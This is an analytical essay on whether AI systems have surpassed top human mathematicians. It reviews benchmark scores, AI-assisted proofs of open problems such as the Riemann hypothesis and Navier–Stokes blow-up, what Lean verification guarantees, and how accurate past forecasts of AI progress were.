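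In June 2026 this difference seemed to matter a lot. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* that the best model solved six of the ten previously unseen problems in First Proof, a test of AI. Claude Fable 5's 88% on Tier 4 came out the same week. The tests used different problems and possibly different models, so the gap between the scores doesn't measure how much harder proofs are. AI has since solved hundreds of open problems, so six out of ten is a poor guide to what it can do now.

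AI is good at proving student-contest problems. Models using the scaffold from *Humanize Olympiad Agents* produced computer-checked proofs for all 672 problems in PutnamBench, which come from a competition for North American undergraduates. The scaffold also solved 251 of the 304 problems in Lean-Eval, another formal problem set, compared with 112 for GPT-5.6 in the official results. Models may have seen solutions to old Putnam problems in training, but they still had to turn those solutions into proofs that the checker would accept.

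Even a test that requires proofs gives the solver a lot of help. An IMO contestant knows that every problem has a solution that a good student can find in an hour or two, and a FrontierMath problem comes with the guarantee that somebody has found an exact answer. Researchers have no such guarantee, and may spend years trying to prove something false, or something true that nobody can prove with existing methods.

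A problem set also can't test whether AI can choose a problem worth solving or invent the concepts needed to state it, because the people who wrote the set have already done both. AI could score 100% on every test described here and still be unable to suggest a problem that a good mathematician would want to work on.

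## Do AI proofs of open problems show that AI surpasses the best mathematicians?

The answer to an open problem can't leak, because nobody has found it yet. The only human baseline is that everyone who tried to solve it has failed. This baseline is strongest for problems like the Riemann hypothesis, which many of the best mathematicians of the past 160 years wanted to prove.

But a problem can look open when somebody has already solved it. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that a model had solved several problems posed by Paul Erdős. Live in the Future reports that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, found that the model had only located solutions in published papers.

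### A benchmark of unsolved problems

Epoch AI built its FrontierMath: Open Problems benchmark from questions that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. Under a call for new problems on the mathematics site 3Blue1Brown, a problem must have no known solution, and at least two professionals must have tried to solve it. A solution must be worth publishing in at least a standard specialist journal, and a computer must be able to check it.

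One of the problems asks for a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 grid of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Finding one is extremely hard, but a simple program can check a proposed grid by comparing all 222,778 pairs of rows. Epoch AI calls such a program a verifier. Requiring one excludes most famous conjectures, because it can't judge a long written argument.

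Mathematicians grade each problem by how much a solution would matter. According to *Moderately Interesting*, a blog post about the first solution, the benchmark then had 15 problems: four "moderately interesting", five "solid results", three "major advances" and three "breakthroughs". An editorial board reviews the proposals. Bloom, a board member, says in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* that every problem is reasonably difficult and interests at least some mathematicians, but that tastes differ too much for anyone to realistically promise more.

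The first solution came in March 2026, when Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a moderately interesting problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points (Epoch AI, *First AI solution on FrontierMath*). Epoch AI then found that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.6 could also solve it some of the time.

In July Epoch AI removed that problem from the benchmark because it decided in hindsight that the problem wasn't notable enough. In March it had dropped another problem with an AI-generated solution, because no solution would have been publishable on its own. Both decisions may well be right, but a benchmark that tends to discard problems after AI solves them will understate what AI can do. The removals also show how hard it is to judge an open problem's importance before anyone has solved it.

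The benchmark grew to 50 problems in July, and Epoch AI later removed one because its verifier might not be able to check the answer. In August, people working with AI solved two of the problems, and Epoch AI had to decide whom to credit. It credited the humans for a problem about a symmetry group called M23, although one of the team's mathematicians said it would be practically impossible to separate the human reasoning from the AI's. It provisionally credited AI with the Hadamard matrix, which three people had found with Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but didn't work alone.

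OpenAI is the only organisation that has bought access to the verifiers. This access matters less than its access to the older FrontierMath problems and their solutions, because a verifier doesn't contain an answer to copy. OpenAI could use a verifier to pick a correct solution out of a million attempts, but it would still have solved the problem.

### The unit distance problem

In May 2026 OpenAI announced the first AI proof that many leading mathematicians found exciting for its own sake. It concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed on a flat surface. OpenAI (2026) quotes a standard book that calls this possibly the best-known problem in its branch of geometry.

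In 1946 Erdős found an arrangement, based on a square grid, with about n^(1 + c/log log n) such pairs, where c is a constant. The term c/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0 the number of pairs stays below a constant times n^(1+ε). OpenAI's model disproved this by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs for a fixed δ > 0.

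The improvement is small. Will Sawin of Princeton University estimates that it gives about 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder. That corresponds to a δ of about 0.014 (2^0.014 ≈ 1.01). But Erdős had conjectured that no such gain was possible. The model used tools that number theorists have had for decades, which the mathematicians involved had thought unlikely to help with a geometry problem.

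OpenAI gave several mathematicians early access, and some of them, including Bloom, wrote a companion paper. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026) quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who called the solution the first autonomous AI result that was exciting in itself.

More results followed over the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that in any network that stays connected when any one link is cut, some collection of loops uses every link exactly twice. People had worked on it for more than 50 years, yet Scientific American reports that the proof is short and that the main human contribution was telling the model not to give up. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, used Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain functions can be reversed. Smithsonian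 Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* notes that the conjecture was on a 1998 list of 18 major problems for the 21st century. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade, each with a formal proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million, is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning its speed becomes infinite at some point. On 8 September OpenAI announced a proof that a flow can blow up when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Gravity is an everyday example of such a force, but the force in a proof can be far more contrived.

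Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used an internal model much more capable than GPT-6 Astra and began the effort on 1 September. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, they worked 880,000 hours in total, which would take one mathematician 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. The proof was checked in Lean, a language for formal proofs.

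On 20 November Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who studies fluids, released a proof that a flow can blow up with no outside force. Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). They directed the work and relied heavily on AI, so their proof is weaker evidence than OpenAI's of what AI can do alone, although its result is more natural.

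### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, limits how irregular the prime numbers can be. Let π(x) be the number of primes up to x, and let Li(x) be the standard estimate of that number. The hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant C and all x ≥ 2,

|π(x) − Li(x)| ≤ C √x log x

So the estimate is never wrong by much more than the square root of x. In thousands of published results, mathematicians assume that the hypothesis is true.

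Anthropic reported in August, in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), that a research version of Claude had already tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis says that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on one line. Claude did raise the share of these zeros proven to lie on that line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

Three months later, also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a complete proof found with Claude. Alpöge's timeline runs from 6 October to 16 November and starts from a newly published result from OpenAI's model. Stepanov's method proves a similar hypothesis in a simpler setting by using polynomials that equal zero many times over at the same point, which have no obvious equivalent for ordinary whole numbers. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Claude suggested imitating the method with a long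 chain of transformations called theta lifts.

Alpöge credits both Claude and himself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Before that, by his account, Alpöge had decided to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and had guided the work towards the right setting for them. We don't know whether Claude would have found that setting alone, or whether many other number theorists could have guided the work as well as Alpöge did.

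### Quantum Yang–Mills theory and four-dimensional spheres

Another Millennium Prize problem concerns pure Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force inside atomic nuclei. Physicists use the theory successfully, but nobody had shown that its quantum version makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked AI proof that it does. This is half of the prize problem, and the other half, about the lowest energy a particle in the theory can have, was still open in late November. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, November 2026), five outside experts accepted the proof but said that the earlier human work it rests on wasn't properly credited.

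In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any smooth space that can be continuously deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere can also be matched with it smoothly, without creases. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the proof has to rule out every possible match. Finding a crease in one isn't enough, since another might work. The proof therefore computes a quantity that must be the same for any two smoothly equivalent spaces, and shows that it differs between the counterexample and the ordinary sphere.

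### What does a Lean check guarantee?

A Lean proof breaks an argument into tiny steps. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the earlier ones and a few standard axioms. If the kernel accepts the last step, the theorem is true, whether a person or a model wrote the proof. Errors can remain only if the kernel has a bug, somebody has added an extra assumption, or the formal theorem isn't the one that mathematicians meant.

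The last of these is the easiest mistake to make. For example, natural numbers in Lean can't be negative, so Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0. Someone who forgets this can write a formal statement that looks like a famous conjecture but is much easier to prove, or is false for a trivial reason. A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it uses.

This was fairly easy for the Riemann hypothesis, even though the proof has about 17 million lines, because the statement is short and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll wrote it as part of a larger project, described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), well before the proof existed, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have adjusted it to make the proof easier.

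Maier reports that within two days, other people testing the remaining risks had confirmed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms and that its copies of the Mathlib files were identical to the official ones. Several independently written kernels also accepted the proof. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) reports that two of these kernels come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof.

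For the four-dimensional spheres, the formal theorem states only that at least one counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six papers, which run to about 465 pages according to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想*, also argue that there are infinitely many such spheres. The formal proof takes a different route from the lead paper, so it doesn't verify that paper's argument. Specialists still have to read what the formal proof doesn't cover. The formal statement also needs careful checking, because OpenAI published it together with the proof. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) sensibly begins by comparing that statement with the standard conjecture.

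### How often does AI succeed?

A list of famous victories doesn't tell us how many problems the AI failed to solve. OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is much more informative, because the company said how many it had tried. An unreleased model attempted about 4,000 open problems from nearly every branch of mathematics. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, so the success rate was

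372 / 4,000 = 9.3%

The rate is lower if we count only complete solutions. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI considered 63% of the 372 problems fully solved and had settled special cases of another 27%. The full solutions are about 234 problems, or 5.9% of the list. Only 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, which is about 156 problems, or 3.9% of the list.

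OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within days and repaired 14 others. A 0.4% withdrawal rate is very low for papers that nobody outside the company had refereed, though more errors may turn up in the results without formal proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that the formal checks completed by the release date found no mistakes by the model, but found a handful in the existing mathematical literature.

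A bigger uncertainty was whether the formal statements matched the original problems. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed this. It takes hundreds of small checks by people who know the many fields the problems come from.

OpenAI's October success rate of 9% is low compared with the scores in earlier tests, but it depends almost entirely on which problems were on the list. OpenAI could have raised the rate to 90% by leaving out the hard problems, or lowered it to 1% by adding thousands that nobody expects to solve this century. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45% for a different set of problems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, improved on the best known solution to 23 of 67 problems, or 34%, and matched it on another 36. Most of those improvements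 were small.

A problem can also be famous without being especially difficult. The October results include 90 of the 500 open problems in mathematics that AI models ranked as most important. That 18% success rate is about twice the rate on the whole list. Famous problems may be easier than they look for a model with knowledge of every field, or OpenAI may have spent more computation on them.

### What would a top mathematician score?

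Nobody knows how many of the 4,000 problems a leading mathematician would have solved. The model's successful results took, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A person who spent three hours on each problem would need 12,000 hours, or six years of full-time work, and would probably solve almost none of them. Spending a month on each problem would take 333 years.

To make a rough guess, suppose an outstanding mathematician solves one problem as significant as these every year for 40 years. That is 40 problems, or 1% of the list, and this person could choose problems that suited their skills, while the model was limited to the problems on the list. To beat the model's 234 full solutions, a person would have to solve about six a year for a whole career. Perhaps a few mathematicians in history have come close to that, but none has done it in every branch of mathematics.

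The list also favours the model, because OpenAI chose only problems that people hadn't solved. As with flaws in old software, the list can't show how many already proved theorems the model would have failed to prove.

A better test would use a new list. The organisers could draw 100 problems at random, give each to two leading specialists for a month without AI, and give the same problems to an AI. At $100 an hour, the specialists' 200 months of work would cost about $3.2 million, which several AI companies could easily afford. If the specialists were as good as the October model, they would solve about nine problems, and the chance of their solving none would be less than one in ten thousand.

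In one of the few direct comparisons, Gómez-Serrano, who led the work with AlphaEvolve, told Quanta Magazine that any one of its results might have taken an expert in that area a few months. At three months each, the 23 improvements would be almost six years of expert work across several specialities. No single expert could have worked on all of these problems at that level, but the system wasn't necessarily better than the best expert on any one of them.

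### Did the machines just outspend people?

OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the Navier–Stokes proof, enough to employ a good team of mathematicians for several years. But money was never the main obstacle to solving the problem. It already carried a $1 million prize, and many excellent mathematicians had spent years on it at their universities' expense.

Most of the October results were far cheaper. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing. If the failed attempts cost the same, trying all 4,000 problems cost between $400,000 and $4 million, or about $1,100 to $10,800 for each of the 372 successes. The higher figure would pay a specialist at $100 an hour for less than three weeks. Very few people could regularly make publishable progress on an open problem in that time, let alone in a field they hadn't chosen.

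### Whose ideas were they?

Every mathematician uses other people's theorems, so using them doesn't count against AI. Proofs are harder to judge when they rely on ideas that people hadn't published, or had published without getting credit.

The Navier–Stokes dispute is the most serious. Buckmaster and Alpöge had been using AI to work on a similar, unpublished result. According to Buckmaster, OpenAI already had a team working on the problem, but turned to the version with an outside force only after hearing rumours of the pair's work. Scientific American reports Buckmaster's claim that OpenAI offered him sole authorship during a tense phone call. OpenAI denies the allegations.

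If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI's agents would still have had to construct the proof, which is an enormous achievement. But even a rumour that a certain approach works helps others decide what to try. The result would then be weaker evidence that AI can choose a promising approach, but about equally strong evidence that it can carry one out.

AI also fails to give credit in more ordinary ways. Melanie Wood, a mathematician who examined the unit distance proof, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* that the literature contained very similar ideas that the model hadn't cited. She said that a human who knew about those results and didn't cite them would be committing professional malpractice. Missing citations also make a proof look more original than it is. Still, the papers with those ideas were available to everyone, and nobody else had used them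 to disprove Erdős's conjecture.

People also set all the questions, so none of these results tests whether AI can ask good ones. Erdős posed the unit distance problem, and OpenAI compiled the list of 4,000. For most of the October problems, people seem to have contributed little else, although OpenAI published its prompts for only ten of the results. Answering a question someone else set is no less of an achievement, since human mathematicians spend much of their time doing the same.

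Companies may also announce only the problems that happened to suit their models. This explains some of the successes, but not the Riemann hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, points out that people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a warning sign of dangerously capable AI.

### What remains unmeasured

When a person proves a theorem, they usually give talks about it, students learn the method, and somebody notices that one step would be useful in another field. Tao worries about losing these benefits, and argues in posts quoted by Quanta Magazine that companies are harvesting solutions in bulk and leaving whole fields less fertile than if people had solved the problems in the traditional way. Tao thinks AI could be used without this damage, so the complaint is mostly about how companies use AI and doesn't show that AI can't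 do better.

AI's ability to explain its work is in doubt. Alpöge and Claude drafted a version of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. A mathematician who read 20 pages every working day would need 50 years to finish it. Alpöge hasn't mastered large parts of the argument and expects that it can be greatly simplified. Until somebody simplifies it, mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but can't fully explain why. If Claude produces a readable version in the next few months, the problem will look temporary.

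AI may also be weaker at building theories. Some of the greatest mathematicians are known mainly for inventing concepts that made old problems easy. In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI results had only applied known techniques. The Riemann proof came later, and Claude's use of theta lifts to imitate Stepanov's method may turn out to be a new technique, but it is hard to tell while nobody understands the whole proof.

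Solving open problems also doesn't show that AI can find good ones. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, says that the bottleneck in building the Open Problems benchmark is coming up with suitable questions, and that AI isn't very good at this. The task is slightly unnatural, because the questions have to be unsolved and interesting, with answers that a computer can easily check. But no benchmark measures the more natural skill of proposing a question that other mathematicians spend the next ten years working on.

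Jacob Hilton's standard includes building and explaining theories, so by that standard the results of 2026 cover only part of mathematics. But Kit Yates, a mathematician at the University of Bath, expects people to look back on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as the moment they realised AI had overtaken humans in mathematics (*The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026).

Yates is probably right about proving theorems. The best AI systems are now superhuman at finding proofs and counterexamples for precisely stated problems, in the strict sense that no individual mathematician could match their results across the whole subject. The unit distance result, the October release and the four-dimensional spheres are enough to support this conclusion without the Riemann hypothesis or the unforced Navier–Stokes proof, in which mathematicians steered the work. The model failed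 on more than 3,600 of the 4,000 problems, so a few specialists may still be better than AI within their own narrow fields.

There isn't enough evidence to say whether AI surpasses the best mathematicians in mathematics as a whole. Of the skills that still lack evidence, explanation would be the easiest to test. Researchers could give one group of graduate students an AI's account of a new theorem and another group an account of the same theorem by an outstanding human expositor, then see which group could better use the method to prove something else. Judging an AI's theories and questions will take longer, because mathematicians often need decades to find out which ones are valuable.

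## How well did forecasters' own tests of superhuman ability work?

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast used three predictions from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. They were that AI would score 92% on the MATH competition problems by 2025, reach 80% on the APPS programming problems in about 2027, and win a gold medal at the IMO in about 2028. AI reached the MATH score slightly early and won the gold medal about three years early. APPS fell out of use before anyone could check that prediction. None of these results would have shown that AI was better than the best experts.

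### The milestones of 2023

APPS contains 10,000 problems from public programming sites, sorted into introductory, interview and competition levels. Metaculus' *When will an AI be able to solve over 80% of competition-level* (2021) counts problems that an AI solves on its first try. In July 2025 the median forecast was April 2027. By October the forecast date was seven weeks later, even though OpenAI's system had since solved all 12 problems at the ICPC World Finals. Forecasters probably had little to react to, because developers had moved on to newer tests and rarely reported APPS scores.

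A question about the easiest APPS problems ran into the same difficulty. Metaculus' *What will state-of-the-art top-1 accuracy on the APPS Benchmark introductory problems* (2022) closed in September 2025, and Metaculus still hadn't resolved it in June 2026. It had resolved two earlier parts of the question. Forecasters expected 11.9% accuracy in one, where the result was 7.08%, and 42.5% in the other, where the result was 54.5%. Only six or seven people made each forecast.

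AI would almost certainly score above 80% on APPS today, since a model that anyone can download solves 83.8% of the newer problems in LiveCodeBench Pro with one program each. But that score would prove little, because models have probably seen many of the APPS solutions in training and the tests are weak. When DeepMind's AlphaCode team checked a sample of programs that had passed the tests, about 60% were wrong. Steinhardt also rated a score of 80% below the very best humans, so reaching it would not establish the claim.

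A question about live contests has aged much better. *Will an AI win a coding contest on Codeforces in 2024?* (RyanBeck, 2024) required an AI to beat everyone who entered a contest. The 489 forecasters put the chance at 1%, and no AI won. The same question would work for any later year, because Codeforces keeps setting new problems and good programmers keep entering.

MATH consists of 12,500 problems from school competitions, mostly American, with short final answers. Its creators tested a few people on 20 of the problems, allowing them an hour and no calculator. A three-time IMO gold medallist got 18 right and missed the other two through arithmetic slips. The 92% milestone therefore roughly matched one excellent former contestant working quickly by hand. OpenAI reported 94.8% for its o1 model in September 2024, leaving almost no room for the test to measure further improvement. The Metaculus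 question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) stayed open to new forecasts until June 2025.

That prediction was fairly accurate, but others about MATH were much too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a 2022 tournament whose participants expected language models to score much lower than they did on MATH and two other benchmarks. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, underestimated AI progress the most.

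The IMO prediction was wrong in the same direction, because AI reached a gold-medal score in July 2025. But about one contestant in twelve wins gold, so the milestone didn't require AI to be the best even at school mathematics.

People also disagreed about what would count. On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, one commenter on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* thought it fair to test a new model on the latest exam after the contest, provided it hadn't seen the problems. Others could reasonably have wanted an official entry. Manifold's *Will an AI win a gold medal on the IOI* settled this beforehand by requiring that the problems be absent from the training data and that the contest be the most recent one.

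### Five theorems for a mathematics faculty

In Steinhardt's most concrete test, the 2030 system and the mathematics faculty at the University of California, San Diego would try to prove the same five theorems. These would be picked at random from the *Electronic Journal of Combinatorics*, which publishes research on counting and arranging discrete objects. The system would pass if it proved a larger fraction than the median faculty member and took less than the median time on the ones it proved. Steinhardt gave it a 50% chance of passing.

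Nobody appears to have run this test. If 60 professors each spent one working day on each theorem at $100 an hour, the test would take 2,400 hours and cost $240,000. A week on each theorem would cost $1.2 million. Using 15 randomly chosen professors instead would reduce the cost of the one-day version to $60,000. Recruiting professors to spend a week on other people's theorems might be harder than finding the money to pay them.

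Most members of a mathematics faculty don't work on combinatorics. A specialist in fluid equations might need days to learn the background to one theorem, so the median professor, given a day for each of the five, could easily solve none. The model would then beat the median score by solving one.

The time limit, which Steinhardt didn't specify, could decide the result. If fewer than half of the professors prove a theorem, there is no median time to beat, unless the organisers count only those who succeeded. With unlimited time, the median professor might prove all five, and then no model could prove a larger fraction.

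Five problems are also very few. Suppose the median professor solves one, and the model can solve one in five theorems of this kind, so it is no better. The model would still solve at least two with probability

1 − 0.8⁵ − 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 26%

Even if it solved all five, the Wilson interval for its true success rate would run from 57% to 100%.

A fair version of the test would need theorems whose proofs aren't public, because the journal is free online and a model may have read it. First Proof is close to this because it uses unseen research questions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model scored six or seven out of ten on it in June. A model that could solve 60% of the journal's theorems would solve at least two out of five 91% of the time.

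Combinatorics may be harder for AI than other subjects. *ComBench* (2026) tested models on 100 olympiad-level combinatorics problems, and the best model averaged 65.4%. Models struggled most when they had to show that an object exists or construct one. But GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture that summer, and the unit distance problem is also combinatorial. AI would very probably pass Steinhardt's test now, years before the deadline. A pass would show that AI is better than a typical professor working mostly outside their own field, a standard far below the level of the best combinatorialists.

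### Stricter definitions

Manifold's *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet?* sets a much stricter test. The AI must be able to solve any problem that fits on one page if a team of winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, can solve it. It must also dominate the best humans on speed and cost. It doesn't have to choose good problems, and its developer doesn't have to release it.

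Traders gave this a 19% chance in October 2025. The question is cancelled if AGI comes first, so the 19% isn't their estimate of the chance that AI will be superhuman at mathematics by 2030. Someone who expects both AGI and superhuman mathematical ability to arrive in 2028 has no reason to bet on "yes".

Some traders were also very pessimistic about AI's mathematical ability. One wrote in 2025 that language models had "no chance" of acing the USA Mathematical Olympiad within a year. That July, a language model reached a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

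It is hard to say whether the AI of December 2026 would satisfy the question. One clause requires that a human with the AI's abilities would count as the greatest mathematician of all time, and the year's proofs are good evidence for that. Another clause requires top scores on every mathematics benchmark. When the creator wrote it, the main benchmarks consisted of problems that people had already solved. Epoch AI has since built benchmarks from unsolved problems, on which even a team of Fields medallists could not get full marks. If the clause covers these benchmarks, it requires far more than the question's definition of superhuman.

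The definition is also awkward to test because one failure can show that an AI doesn't meet it, but no number of successes can fully confirm that it does. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall* applies the same idea on a smaller scale by challenging readers to find a mathematics problem that its author could solve and none of the leading models could. It initially put the chance that no such problem would turn up at 67%. This is an easy way to learn that AI has passed one person. A version with the best mathematicians would be informative for longer, but they would have to keep looking for problems.

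The Manifold market *Will AI be better every human at proving Math theorems* resolves "yes" if, on a typical open conjecture, a publicly available AI working alone is more likely to succeed within a fixed time than a human without AI. Traders gave "yes" an 18% chance in April 2026, though only a dozen people had taken part.

Whether AI outperforms humans depends on how much time each gets. OpenAI's October model fully solved 6% of the problems on its list, which hardly any human could match by spending an afternoon on each. Over ten years, a specialist might still be more likely than the model to settle a conjecture in their own field. The model also wasn't public, so its results wouldn't count.

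Manifold's *Will an AI make a new breakthrough on the hardest math problems* avoids such judgments by using Epoch AI's Open Problems benchmark. It resolves yes if, by the end of 2027, an AI solves one of the problems graded as a breakthrough. Traders put the chance at 51% in April. The rule is clear, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't satisfy it unless the hypothesis is on Epoch AI's list.

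### How accurate were the forecasts for 2025?

The best record of forecasts about specific benchmarks comes from a survey by AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, describe how 421 people predicted the best scores at the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to be better and cheaper than human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the outcomes:

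| Benchmark | Score when the survey opened | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath needs some qualification because OpenAI announced o3, with a reported score of 24%, while the survey was open. That score was already higher than the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* shows that 275 of the 413 people on the leaderboard answered after the announcement, so most of them knew about a twelvefold improvement that the others had not seen.

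Forecasters were furthest off on Cybench, which has 40 tasks from four professional-level capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests. The fastest human team on each task took between two minutes and almost 25 hours. The outcome was 82%, or about 33 tasks, eight more than forecasters expected. Epoch AI read the reasons given by a few dozen forecasters. Some thought the tasks looked hard but didn't extrapolate the trend in scores. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny.

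The survey also gave forecasters an outdated starting point. It listed the best Cybench score as 35%, but a US government institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If forecasters had expected the same 27-point gain from 45%, they would have predicted 72%, and their error would have been half as large.

Forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified for almost the opposite reason. They knew that companies were working hard to raise their scores on it, and that scores on other tests had often risen quickly to the maximum. Epoch AI was slightly puzzled that scores on this test didn't do the same, because different models had together solved 87% of the tasks. It doubted that faulty tasks were keeping scores at 80%. OpenAI later found faulty tests in many of the tasks that models still failed, so faults may explain more of the gap than Epoch AI thought.

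A perfect Cybench score couldn't have shown that AI was better than the best hackers, because at least one human team had solved each task, making the combined human score 100%. RE-Bench provides a better comparison because 70 skilled engineers attempted its tasks. With eight hours, the median engineer scored 0.66 and one at the 90th percentile scored 1.22. The AI score of 1.13 was well above the median and slightly below the 90th percentile, but it covered only five of the seven tasks.

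The survey had sensible rules on what counted. They excluded o3's announced 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified because it was the best of five attempts, and a working engineer can't look at the hidden tests to choose among five answers. Other questions used OpenAI's own risk ratings. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category when it rewrote its rating system in April 2025, so nobody could settle the question about persuasion.

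Forecasters still tend to expect progress to slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a survey that began in April 2026, when the best 80% time horizon on METR's software tasks was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, which would mean doubling about every seven months. If it kept doubling about every four months, as it has recently, it would reach six hours.

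### The surprise on FrontierMath Tier 4

In its next survey, AI Digest asked forecasters to predict the best score by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* uses the same question. The AI gets one answer per problem, and running it can't cost more than paying people for the same result.

The AI won't solve every problem, so the question needs a rule for that budget that stops the AI from looking cheap merely because it skipped the hard ones. The organisers rank the problems by how much people would charge to solve them. If the AI solves 60%, they add up the cost of the cheapest 60%, then add the cost of the most expensive of those once for every problem the AI failed. Suppose ten problems would cost $1,000, $2,000 and so on up to $10,000. An AI that solved six could spend $45,000, which is $21,000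 for the cheapest six plus 4 × $6,000 for the other four.

Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had solved 15 of 48 problems, or 31%, which was the starting point for 2026. In February, Manifold traders thought a final score between 60% and 70% was most likely and put the chance of 90% or more at 4%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* then reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In May, traders still put the chance of 90% or more at 4%.

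GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September, or 40 of the 41 private problems. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology site, reports that Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved. The problem's author, the mathematician Jay Pantone, said that earlier models looked for numerical shortcuts but Astra's solution was quite close to Pantone's own. Epoch AI had once written that some of its published examples might go unsolved by AI for decades. AI models had solved every Tier 4 problem within 14 months of the tier's launch.

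Part of the surprise comes from Epoch AI's correction of the problem set in June. Faulty problems in the old version may have limited even a perfect mathematician to about 62%, in which case Astra would have scored about 60% and the traders' favourite range might have been almost exactly right. But the traders presumably expected AI to miss a third of the problems because they were too difficult. They underestimated AI and also assumed the answer key was more accurate than it was, and these mistakes may have nearly cancelled out.

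Manifold's question remained valid after the correction because its rules required using an updated version of comparable difficulty. Metaculus annulled the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, probably because of the same correction.

### What makes a criterion last?

A fixed score stops being useful once AI reaches it, and people then have to argue about whether it was high enough. A comparison with people stays useful longer because they can attempt new problems each year, so the Codeforces question still makes sense while the APPS question doesn't. The people chosen also have to be strong enough. Even if the San Diego test ran every year with new theorems, it wouldn't compare AI with the best mathematicians.

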